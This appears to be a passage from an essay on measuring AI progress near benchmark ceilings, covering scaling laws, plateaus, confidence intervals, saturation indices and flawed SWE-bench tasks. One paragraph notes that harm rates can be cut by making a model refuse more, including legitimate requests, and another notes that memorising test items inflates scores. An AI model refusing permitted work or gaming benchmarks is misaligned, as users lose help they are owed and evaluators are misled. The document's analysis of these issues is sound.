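Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026) raises a different objection, that a typical benchmark is a grab-bag of tasks whose selection gives some ranges of ability more points than others. On FrontierMath, for example, a sudden jump of 20 points means about 60 more solved problems. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that solves 60 similar problems. Vaintrob says that she has no real background in statistics and did not vet the post carefully, but this point needs little statistics.

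*A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in benchmark design. A thousand questions of similar difficulty separate models sharply, but only within a narrow band of ability. Spreading the same thousand questions over a wide range of difficulty covers more models but leaves few questions at each level, so the results are noisier. A ten-point gain therefore means different amounts of progress on the two benchmarks, and the slope in the index is an attempt to correct for that.

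Vaintrob doubts that combining benchmarks cancels out the distortions, because designers choose tasks under similar pressures. Designers want tests that separate the models available at the time, and they tend to write tasks about whatever those models are learning to do. She suggests that 20 benchmarks showing one trend might provide only about three independent pieces of evidence.

Lewis applies this worry to an apparent acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress among leading models roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, several months before the rise of reasoning models. Lewis places the change in mid-2024, close to the shift to reasoning models but also to a wave of new benchmarks, most of which tested mathematics, programming or multi-step reasoning. He calculated that the slopes of benchmarks released from 2024 onwards were on average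 about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. If the tests shifted towards the new models' strengths, some of the acceleration in "general" capability came from the choice of tests. He calls his evidence far from conclusive, because the slopes would look the same if the newer tests simply separated models better and the index correctly adjusted for that.

The index also assumes that one number can summarise a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strictly true, since Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests work with images. Researchers disagree about how many numbers are needed, and *ADELE technical blog* cites analyses that found one, two or three underlying factors. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant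 factor in such analyses can be little more than a proxy for model size. If capability has several dimensions, the size of an overall gain depends on how much weight each one gets, and no formula for the curve can determine those weights.

### A better scale cannot separate perfect scorers

Choi developed a scale with a real top, where 1 means complete mastery, and ran a simulation to test whether it works better near the limit than a scale that runs to infinity. He generated answers from the standard logistic model, then raised the simulated test-takers' average ability until about a quarter of them answered everything correctly. He then checked how closely each scale's ranking of the top fifth of test-takers matched their true abilities, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect ranking.

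| Test-takers with perfect scores | Standard scale | Bounded scale | Distinct estimates in the top fifth (standard / bounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.545 | 0.537 | 369 / 368 |
| 7.4% | 0.375 | 0.367 | 113 / 113 |
| 24.7% | 0.276 | 0.281 | 43.3 / 43.3 |

Both scales got much worse as perfect scores became more common, and the gap between them stayed below 0.01. Test-takers who answer every question correctly have identical records, so no model of those records can separate them. Only harder questions can. The same must be true of two AI systems that both score 100% on a benchmark, or that both produce no harmful outputs on the same set of prompts.

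The absolute level of mastery that a perfect score represents is just as uncertain. Choi reanalysed results from a law school admission test and estimated that perfect scorers had reached 67%, 75% or 100% of mastery, depending on the method.

He also tested how well both models and the plain percentage correct predicted performance on the full set of questions. When test-takers answered only 12 easy questions, the plain percentage had an average error of 0.238, compared with about 0.10 for either model. When a very able group answered the full set, the plain percentage did best, with an error of 0.054, compared with 0.068 for the bounded model and 0.094 for the standard one, because both models pull high scores towards the average. This suggests that an item response model is most useful for comparing AI systems that took different benchmarks, and much less useful when every system took the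 same nearly saturated test.

### Claims that survive rescaling

Changing the scale doesn't affect which of two systems scored higher on the same test, whether a system passed a stated threshold, or whether it leads on every test in a set, as long as the new scale preserves the order of scores. The larger of two gains also stays larger when its range contains the other's, so a rise from 90% to 99% is larger than a rise from 95% to 98% on any such scale.

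Whether progress is slowing down or speeding up depends on the scale. One gain is larger than another on every scale that keeps scores in the same order only if its range contains the other's, and successive gains cover adjacent ranges. If a developer's models score 90%, then 96%, then 99%, the second gain is half the first in percentage points (3 against 6) but almost 50% larger in log-odds (1.42 against 0.98). Rankings by average score can also change with the scale unless one system leads on every test.

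Failure counts can be compared without choosing a scale of capability. If an update cuts failures from 20 to 10 per thousand on a given set of tasks, it has halved them, whatever the right scale turns out to be. The same update raises the success rate from 98% to 99%, and saying that this is 18 times as much progress as a rise from 50% to 51% assumes that success rates follow a logistic curve as capability grows, while saying that the two gains are equal assumes a straight line.

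## Are the last points harder to gain?

People who say that the last few points are harder to gain may mean any of three things. Each further point may take more computing power or labour. The tasks the system still fails may be more difficult than the ones it passes. Or the score may have little room to rise, since a system at 98% can gain at most two points. One of these can be true without the others. For example, if a single faulty setting causes all the failures of a system at 98%, its developers might gain both remaining points in an afternoon, even though the score has little room to rise.

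### What a power law implies about cost

Researchers usually measure the cost of training in compute, the amount of calculation that goes into it. As Kearns recounts, Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that language models predict text better as compute grows, and that the improvement follows a power law. Suppose that a benchmark's failure rate f also falls as a power of compute C:

f = k × C^(−α)

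To lower the failure rate from f₁ to f₂, a developer must then multiply compute by

(f₁ / f₂)^(1/α)

The exponent α sets how quickly extra compute pays off. The table uses 0.1 as an illustration, with two larger values for comparison.

| Change in success rate | Share of failures removed | Compute multiplier, α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 2% | 1.2 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
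| 50% to 75% | 50% | 1,024 | 10 | 2 |
| 98% to 99% | 50% | 1,024 | 10 | 2 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 90% | 10 billion | 2,154 | 10 |

If the failure rate follows a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.1, going from 98% to 99% takes about 1,000 times the compute, while going from 50% to 51% takes only about 1.2 times. But going from 50% to 75% also takes about 1,000 times, because under a power law, halving the failure rate takes the same factor of compute anywhere on the scale. Points near 100% require more compute because each one is a larger share of the remaining failures.

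A logistic curve in the logarithm of compute behaves almost identically near the top. On that curve the odds of success are (C / C_mid)^B, where C_mid is the compute that gives a score of 50% and B sets the steepness. Near 100%, the odds are roughly 1/f, where f is the failure rate, so f falls roughly as a power of compute with exponent B. With B at 0.1, going from 98% to 99% takes about 1,130 times as much compute, while going from 50% to 51% takes about 1.5 times as much.

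Both formulas assume that enough compute would eventually bring the score to 100%. If the score levels off at 99.5% instead, going from 98% to 99% cuts the distance to that plateau from 1.5 points to 0.5, a factor of three. With an exponent of 0.1, that takes 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times the compute. If the score levels off at 99%, no finite amount of compute will bring it to 99%. Forecasting how much compute the last points will take therefore requires a good estimate of the plateau as well as the exponent.

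### How well do power laws fit benchmark scores?

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy directly to compute. The team, at Apple, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Their formula is

−ln(s) = k / C^α

where s is the accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests. Near 100%, −ln(s) is almost exactly the failure rate (at 99% it is 0.01005), so this is the power law above. Lower down it bends into an S shape, which a power law in the failure rate does not.

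Krajewski and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to their smaller training runs and predicting scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions missed by two percentage points on average, ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). That is good forecasting over most of the range, but a two-point error is as large as the gap between 98% and 100%. Predictions across a 6.7-fold increase in compute are also weak evidence about a 1,000-fold increase. The researchers assumed a ceiling of 100%, but also offered a variant with a lower ceiling for benchmarks that contain mislabelled questions.

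The exponent differs between benchmarks, so no single figure gives the compute needed to halve errors. The value of 0.1 is realistic for loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) estimated an exponent of 0.091 for the part of the loss that more compute can remove, so halving that part would take about 2,000 times the compute. Their method also used models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%. But loss is different from failure rate, because a model can pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question long before it gives that answer a high probability. A small fall in loss may therefore change many answers or none.

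Even for loss, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the power law as a local empirical model, since different ranges of compute can have different slopes. That is a good reason to distrust the table's figure of ten billion. The arithmetic is right, but nobody has observed a single power law holding over that range.

### Plateaus in reinforcement learning

After learning to predict text, most current models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and a program rewards correct answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on how performance grows at this stage. They held back 1,000 mathematics problems from training, had the model attempt each one 16 times at regular intervals, and fitted this curve to the average pass rate R:

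R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the plateau. In their longest run, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run and estimated a plateau of 64.5%. The pass rate did level off near 65%.

A power law fitted to the same first half put the plateau at 100%. The estimate dropped to 74% when the researchers left out more of the early data, starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead of 1,500. Khatri and colleagues show algebraically that the two formulas are practically the same at high compute, but most of the data came from earlier in the run. A forecaster who chose the power law would have expected 35 points more progress than occurred.

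For this model, then, further points began to require a lot more compute when the score reached the low sixties. The steepness B also differed greatly from the exponents for loss. It was about 2 in a set of shorter runs, which means that late in training, halving the distance to the plateau takes only about 1.4 times the compute. More of the same training would not reduce the distance from the plateau to 100%.

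The plateau depended on the training recipe as much as on the task. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, the estimated plateau rose from 52% to 61%, well beyond their error margin of about two points. Letting the model write longer answers also raised the plateau. A larger model had a much higher plateau and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

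A plateau is hard to recognise before reaching it. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and programming. They compared the S-shaped curve with a formula that has no plateau, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly. The researchers then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed close to the formula without a plateau, but the mixed run flattened, so the S-shaped curve predicted its average score better.

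*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from shorter runs, most of which cover only the early part of the curve. It argues that nobody can identify the plateau reliably until training is long enough to approach it. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the curve to the share of theorems a system has proved, and its estimated plateau moved by only 1.1% when the researchers dropped a random half of the data points. That check shows that the estimate is stable if the formula is right, but it doesn't test the formula. Cheng and colleagues had two formulas that fitted equally well but gave different predictions for what came next.

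### Can every task reach 100%?

Some plateaus may come from the task itself. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. A complete arithmetic problem determines its answer, so the ceiling is 100%. A question that leaves out a relevant fact has a lower ceiling, which a developer can raise by supplying the fact. When the request is for a good poem, the right output depends partly on the reader's taste, and no amount of training or context removes that uncertainty.

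Majumdar compared the best scores on benchmarks where the leading models were nearly tied. The best scores were close to perfect on all the mathematics benchmarks, but on most writing benchmarks they had levelled off well below the maximum. This fits the theory, but a judge who never gives full marks for writing would produce the same pattern. The theory can't explain the plateau at 65% in the reinforcement-learning study, because that study used mathematics problems with checkable answers. Ho and colleagues mention a more mundane cause of plateaus, errors in the benchmark.

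### The tasks that remain

If a benchmark mixes easy and hard items, a system will generally pass the easy ones first, and the remaining failures will be mostly hard. This alone can slow progress, as repeated attempts show. Suppose a system gets k attempts at each problem and earns credit if any attempt succeeds. On a problem with success rate p, the chance of failing every time is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Suppose also that two invented benchmarks have the same average success rate, but one consists of identical problems and the other mixes difficulties. In the mixed benchmark, the success rate per attempt is 1 in 2 on 90% of the problems, 1 in 20 on 9% of them, and 1 in 200 on the remaining 1%.

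| Attempts per problem | Failures, identical problems | Failures, mixed problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 6.4% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 0.7% |

On the mixed benchmark, each tenfold increase in attempts removes roughly nine tenths of the failures, so the first increase gains 48 points and the next gains less than six. This pattern comes from the few very hard problems, which account for nearly all the failures by the end, and no individual problem follows it. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives this explanation, from earlier research, for the power laws observed in repeated attempts. Something similar may explain the power laws in training compute, but Krajewski and colleagues describe that link as an open question.

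In reinforcement learning, a model also has fewer problems left to learn from as its success rate rises. The method that Khatri and colleagues studied learns from differences between attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem it solves 16 times out of 16. If every problem had a success rate of 50%, nearly all of them would produce at least one failure in 16 attempts. At a success rate of 98%, only 28% of problems would do so, at 99% only 15%, and at 99.9% fewer than 2%. Most of the compute would then go to problems that the model solves on every attempt. Developers can avoid some of this waste. Khatri and colleagues stopped using any problem that the model had solved at least 90% of the time, and the estimated plateau rose.

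### Does every nine take the same amount of work?

In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that "every single nine is the same amount of work". He led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, and recalled that his team went through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years.

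On this account, going from 98% to 99% (0.30 nines) takes about 34 times as much work as going from 50% to 51% (0.009 nines). At a rate of two or three nines in five years, going from 98% to 99% would take six to nine months. This is much more optimistic than a power law in compute, where each nine multiplies the total compute by a constant factor and so requires a larger addition than the last. The two agree only if "work" means something like the number of times a team has doubled its resources.

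Karpathy's claim is weak evidence because he gave no failure counts and didn't say whether a trial was a mile, a journey or a manoeuvre. He was also unsure how many nines there had been, and three nines rather than two would mean a final failure rate ten times lower. His recollection concerns driver assistance, in which a person supervises the car. His account does support a weaker point, that an impressive demonstration can come years before a dependable product. He said that a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014 had made him think self-driving was close.

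Karpathy also mentioned "pockets of behavior that need patching", and this suggests when his rule would hold. Suppose that engineers fix one cause of failure at a time, starting with the most common, and that each fix takes equal effort. The work per nine then depends on how the failures are spread over their causes:

| How common the causes are | Fixes to remove 90% of failures | Fixes for the next 90% | Fixes for the next 90% after that |
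|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 causes, all equally common | 900 | 90 | 9 |
| Each cause accounts for half of the failures left by the previous fixes | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 |
| The cause ranked r is 1/r² as common as the top one | 6 | 55 | about 550 |

Each additional nine takes the same work only in the middle row. Later nines take less work when failures have many equally common causes, and more when there is a long tail of rare causes. Each rare cause probably also takes more effort to fix, because engineers have to find it first. A developer who recorded the cause of each failure could check which row applies.

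### The same treatment with less room to move

A small gain in points may mean only that there was little left to gain. Suppose a drug prevents half of all heart attacks. Among 100 patients with a 40% risk, it prevents 20, and among 100 patients with a 2% risk, it prevents one. It prevents fewer in the second group because fewer would have occurred, not because they were harder to prevent.

Medical researchers have studied whether treatments really work like this using meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials. Jonathan Deeks (2002), in *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic for clinical trials with binary outcomes*, examined 551 systematic reviews. Proportional measures of benefit were on average more consistent across trials than absolute ones, and relative risks (one risk divided by another) were about as consistent as odds ratios. In a second sample of 114 meta-analyses,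 treatments meant to prevent a bad event had their largest absolute benefits where the event was most common, as would happen if each treatment prevented a fixed share of the events.

Researchers still dispute which proportional measure is better. Doi and colleagues (2022), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, recommended odds ratios, which they regard as portable between groups with different baseline risks. A relative risk cannot be fully portable, because a risk of 60% cannot double without exceeding 100%. Xiao and colleagues (2022) replied in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* that this reasoning is circular. They checked 20,198 meta-analyses and found that either measure can vary with baseline risk, depending on the setting. Doi and colleagues attributed such variation in odds ratios to a statistical bias.

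The choice between relative risk and odds ratio makes little difference when both failure rates are low. A fall from 2% to 1% gives a relative risk of 0.50 and an odds ratio of 0.495. The choice matters more when someone uses results from a weak system to predict what a method will do for a strong one. Suppose the method cuts the weak system's failure rate from 50% to 25%, and the strong system fails 2% of the time without it. The strong system's predicted failure rate with the method is 1% if the relative risk stays constant, and about 0.7% if the odds ratio does.

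Given the medical evidence, it is reasonable to expect that a method that removes half of a weak AI system's failures will also remove about half of a stronger system's, and so gain fewer points. This could easily be wrong in a particular case, because the stronger system's remaining failures may have different causes. None of the scaling studies above tested this directly by applying one method to many systems with different failure rates and comparing the shares of failures removed.

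### When late gains come cheaply

The power laws describe what happens when developers add compute and change little else. Late gains can be much easier when the remaining failures share a cause. GPT-6 Astra's 37-point rise on ARC-AGI-3 came from preserving the model's hidden reasoning between requests, so most of the failures under the standard setup evidently had to do with lost information. With an exponent of 0.1, cutting failures from 37.3% to 0.1% by adding compute would have taken about 5 × 10²⁵ times as much.

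A new method can also move a system onto a different curve. Khatri and colleagues tested a change in numerical precision that raised the plateau by nine points, which more training under the old recipe would not have done. Such changes are hard to forecast, and a curve fitted to one recipe can't predict the effect of the next. Over several years, late gains may therefore take far less effort on average than any single curve implies.

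Scores can also rise easily because a system has trained on the test items or very similar ones. Kearns notes that models can reach unrealistic scores by memorising benchmark data during training. The last items then need not be hard, since recalling a memorised answer is no harder for a difficult question than for an easy one. Legitimate practice on a narrow type of task can have a milder effect of the same kind. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics consistently improved mathematics scores, but its effect on other subjects varied in size and even in direction.

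None of these studies fitted a curve to a harm rate, and the link between effort and results may be even looser for harm rates. Claude Opus 5's harm rate was 60% lower with the standing instructions of Anthropic's consumer site, without any further training. A developer can also lower a harm rate by making the model refuse more requests, and a model that refused everything would have a harm rate of zero. But the model then also refuses more legitimate requests, so a reduction in harm that took little effort is hard to judge without the rate of mistaken refusals.

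## How much of a small gain near the ceiling is real?

Luck, mistakes in the test and earlier exposure to the answers can each raise a score from 98% to 99% when the system has not improved. Luck is the easiest of these to quantify.

### Sampling noise

A benchmark's items are only some of the questions its designers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool, and treats the score as an estimate of how the system would do on the whole pool. The standard error is the typical size of the mistake in that estimate. For items marked right or wrong, it is

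standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the success rate and n is the number of items. On 500 items, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points at 50%, 0.63 at 98% and 0.44 at 99%. It falls near the ceiling because nearly every item has the same result, so swapping one set of items for another changes little.

This has a surprising consequence: a one-point gain is easier to detect near the ceiling than in the middle of the scale. If two systems take separate samples of items, we get the standard error of the gap between them by squaring their two standard errors, adding them and taking the square root. Researchers usually call a gap significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors, because two equally good systems would differ by that much only 5% of the time. The number of items needed for each system is then

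n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Change in success rate | Items per system for a gap of this size to be significant | Items per system for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 19,200 | 39,200 |
| 98% to 99% | 1,130 | 2,320 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 520 | 1,060 |

The last column is longer because the observed gap falls below the true one by chance about half the time. The bottom row is rough because a system at 99.9% would fail about once in 1,060 items.

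On SWE-bench Verified, a gain from 98% to 99% means solving 495 of the 500 tasks instead of 490. That gap is 1.3 standard errors, and two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

Relative error reductions and nines make a gain near the ceiling look larger than percentage points do, but they also make the noise look larger. A count of k failures is typically off by about √k, so a count of five could easily have been three or seven. Going from ten failures to five is a 50% relative error reduction, but its 95% interval runs from an 83% reduction to a 45% increase.

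### Intervals for scores close to 100%

The textbook 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. At 100% the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width, whether the system answered 20 questions or 5,000. With one to three failures in 500, the interval's upper end passes 100%. The formula fails because it uses the observed score in place of the true success rate, and a system with a true rate of 99% will sometimes answer every question correctly.

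The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated at p. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead. It leaves out a true rate only if, under that rate, the chance of a score at least as high as the observed one, or the chance of one at least as low, is below 2.5%.

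| Result on 500 items | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 490 correct | 96.8% to 99.2% | 96.4% to 98.9% | 96.4% to 99.0% |
| 495 correct | 98.1% to 99.9% | 97.7% to 99.6% | 97.7% to 99.7% |
| 500 correct | 100% to 100% | 99.2% to 100% | 99.3% to 100% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook interval for large samples.) They drew a true success rate at random, generated right and wrong answers from it, and checked how often each method's interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval came close to its stated level even on very short tests. Clopper-Pearson intervals were generally wider than necessary.

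The 2.5-point shortfall understates the problem near the ceiling because it is an average over true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and few of the simulated systems were near the ceiling. For a system with a true rate of 99%, the textbook interval on 100 questions contains that rate only about 63% of the time, because 37% of the time the system answers every question correctly and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. With 500 questions, the interval still contains the true rate only about 87% of the time.

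Bowyer and colleagues accept that the textbook method works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and Miller, who recommends the method, also advises designers to write at least 1,000. Near the ceiling, though, the interval's reliability depends more on the number of failures than on the number of questions. A system with a true rate of 99.9% would fail five of 5,000 questions on average, the same number as a system with a true rate of 99% on 500 questions. The textbook interval is about equally unreliable in both cases.

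Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian method, which starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and updates on the results. Its output is easier to interpret because it can include the probability that one system is better than another. For scores of 495 and 490 out of 500, from separate samples, the probability that the higher-scoring system is better is about 90%. This is decent evidence of an improvement, but a reader who saw only "99% against 98%" might well assume the evidence was stronger.

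### Comparing two systems item by item

Developers usually give both systems the same items, and analysing the results as if they had not discards useful information. Hard items tend to be hard for both systems, so comparing scores item by item cancels out much of the luck in the choice of items. Miller shows that this reduces the variance of the gap by twice the covariance between the two systems' scores, divided by the number of items, without requiring any extra data.

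Items that both systems solve or both fail say nothing about which is better. That leaves the items on which they differ. If the systems were equally good, each such item would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The exact version of McNemar's test calculates how often coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For a rise from 490 to 495, it depends on how the five extra successes came about:

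| Items only the new system solved | Items only the old system solved | Chance of a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 6% |
| 7 | 2 | 18% |
| 10 | 5 | 30% |

With one run of each system, a net gain of five items or fewer cannot reach the 5% significance level by this test, however long the benchmark is. This holds even if the new system keeps every old success. Six new successes and no losses would just reach it, with a p-value of 3%.

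Larger gaps can be clear even close to the ceiling. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 systems on 642 software tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of them, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%, leaving 4, 6 and 20 failures. The two Claude models differ by only two tasks, so their order could easily be luck. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by 16, and if they were equally good, the chance of such an uneven split would be below 0.2% however their failures overlap. But each model ran inside its own developer's coding software, so some of that gap may come from the software.

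Two other problems can make the standard error too small. The first is that many models choose their words partly at random, so their scores vary between runs. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, one model's scores can vary by more than the reported gap between two models. Anthropic reduces this noise by averaging its SWE-bench scores over five runs. But running 500 tasks five times doesn't give 2,500 independent results, and more runs can't remove the chance involved in which tasks the designers picked.

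The second problem is that related items tend to succeed or fail together. Miller allowed for this on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and calculated a standard error three times the usual one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

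Comparing many systems creates more false alarms, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out. Eleven systems form 55 pairs. If all the systems were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about three significant differences on average. However, many benchmark articles don't test their comparisons. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 such articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

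### How many benchmarks can still separate the best systems?

Akhtar and colleagues, whose definition of saturation requires the top models to be both indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, also built an index of saturation and applied it to their 60 benchmarks. It compares the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ with an estimate of the noise:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

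SE = √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n}

The index is near 1 when the top five models' scores are close together and near 0 when they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues called saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above. They found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached at least 0.9.

The SE is the ordinary standard error of a gap except in one respect: it divides by the square root of n instead of n. The benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the researchers did not want the largest ones to look unsaturated merely because their standard errors were tiny. The effect of this choice is large. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%:

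| | Dividing by √n, as in the index | Dividing by n |
|---|---|---|
| Items counted | 22.4 | 500 |
| Standard error of the gap | 3.4 points | 0.7 points |
| Gap in standard errors (R) | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| Index | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |

An ordinary significance test would not find a significant difference between these two models either, since 1.40 is below 1.96. But the index treats 500 questions as if they were 22, so a high value describes how bunched the scores are and does not establish that the models are statistically indistinguishable. When the researchers used n itself instead of its square root, the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of five categories. The ranking is therefore fairly robust, but the count of 29 depends heavily on using the square root.

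The formula also leaves out the second half of the definition, closeness to the ceiling. LiveBench, a collection of regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 although the top models score only about 79% on it. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as probable stagnation. So the leading models have bunched together on the 29 benchmarks, but those benchmarks may not all be nearly solved.

Benchmark age and test size had the most consistent links with saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests tended to be less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. A larger n reduces the standard error, which lowers the index for the same scores.

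Keeping test items private made no visible difference to how long benchmarks lasted, and the researchers advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. The evidence for this is thin, since only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks with open-ended questions didn't last longer than multiple-choice ones either. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of a similar age. ARC-AGI was one example, although leading models now score 97.5% on its first version.

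Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or test items that had leaked into training data. These benchmarks were more saturated than the others, but they were also about 20 months older on average, so the study does not establish whether the problems contributed to the saturation. Akhtar and colleagues, in their conference slides, describe saturation on a benchmark with known flaws as the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about capability is settled.

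### Wrong answer keys and the attainable maximum

A longer test reduces luck but does nothing about wrong answers in the key. Suppose that 4% of a benchmark's keys are wrong. A faultless system disagrees with all of them and scores 96%, which is the attainable maximum. Now suppose that a system improves from 94% to 95.5%:

| | Score | Apparent failures | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 94% | 6% | 2% |
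| After | 95.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Share removed | | 25% | 75% |

Four points of the apparent failure rate come from wrong answer keys, so no improvement in the system could remove them. Measured against the attainable maximum, the system has eliminated three quarters of its real mistakes. Wrong keys can make progress near the ceiling look much smaller than it is.

Because 4% of this benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 96%. A system can score 97% only by matching at least a quarter of the wrong keys. It may have made the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, guessed luckily on a multiple-choice question, or memorised the key. None of these is an improvement, so above 96% a higher score is a worse sign.

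Graders also make mistakes in the other direction and pass bad work. Let f be the true failure rate, r the share of good outputs that the grader wrongly fails, and w the share of bad outputs that it wrongly passes. Then

observed failure rate = r + f × (1 − r − w)

If a grader wrongly fails a fraction r of good outputs, the observed failure rate can't fall below r. Wrongly passing bad outputs lowers the observed rate proportionally. For example, if a grader passes a fifth of bad outputs and makes no other mistakes, true failure rates of 2% and 1% appear as 1.6% and 0.8%, so the observed rate still halves.

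The formula also applies to harm rates, where the grader is often another AI model. Suppose a grader misses a fifth of harmful outputs and wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand. If the true harm rate falls from 0.2% to 0.1%, the observed rate falls from 0.26% to 0.18%. The true rate has halved, but the reported reduction is only 31%. When harm is this rare, a false-positive rate of 0.1% is enough to distort the result.

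The attainable maximum can also be below 100% when humans do the grading. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked software maintainers whether they would accept AI-written code changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. As a baseline, the maintainers also judged the benchmark's human-written reference solutions, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI-written changes by 68%, so that matching the reference solutions counts as 100%.

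### What audits have found

The best-documented errors are in programming benchmarks. In SWE-bench and its successors, a system reads a description of a fault in a real program and writes a patch, or change to the code. Hidden tests then check whether the patch works. The designers took most of these tests from the original human fix, so a test may require details missing from the description.

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove invalid tasks. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. Epoch AI later estimated that 5 to 10% of those 500 were still invalid. The 10% figure assumes that problems solved by only one or two of five AI submissions were invalid as often as the harder problems Epoch had examined.

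*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a larger audit. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one task, the hidden tests require a function named `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a correct patch that uses another name fails.

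The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, not to all 500. But it shows that flaws are concentrated in the tasks a strong system fails, which are the ones that matter near the ceiling.

Other researchers have looked for tests that are too lenient. *RoboBugBench* (2026) cites an analysis in which 77% of SWE-bench Verified tasks allowed at least one incorrect patch to pass. The share of successes that are false may differ from 77%, because a system may never write the incorrect patch. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a more direct check, in which stricter tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the 30 leading submissions, and all 30 changed rank. Lenient grading evidently helped some systems more than others, so it could create or hide a small lead.

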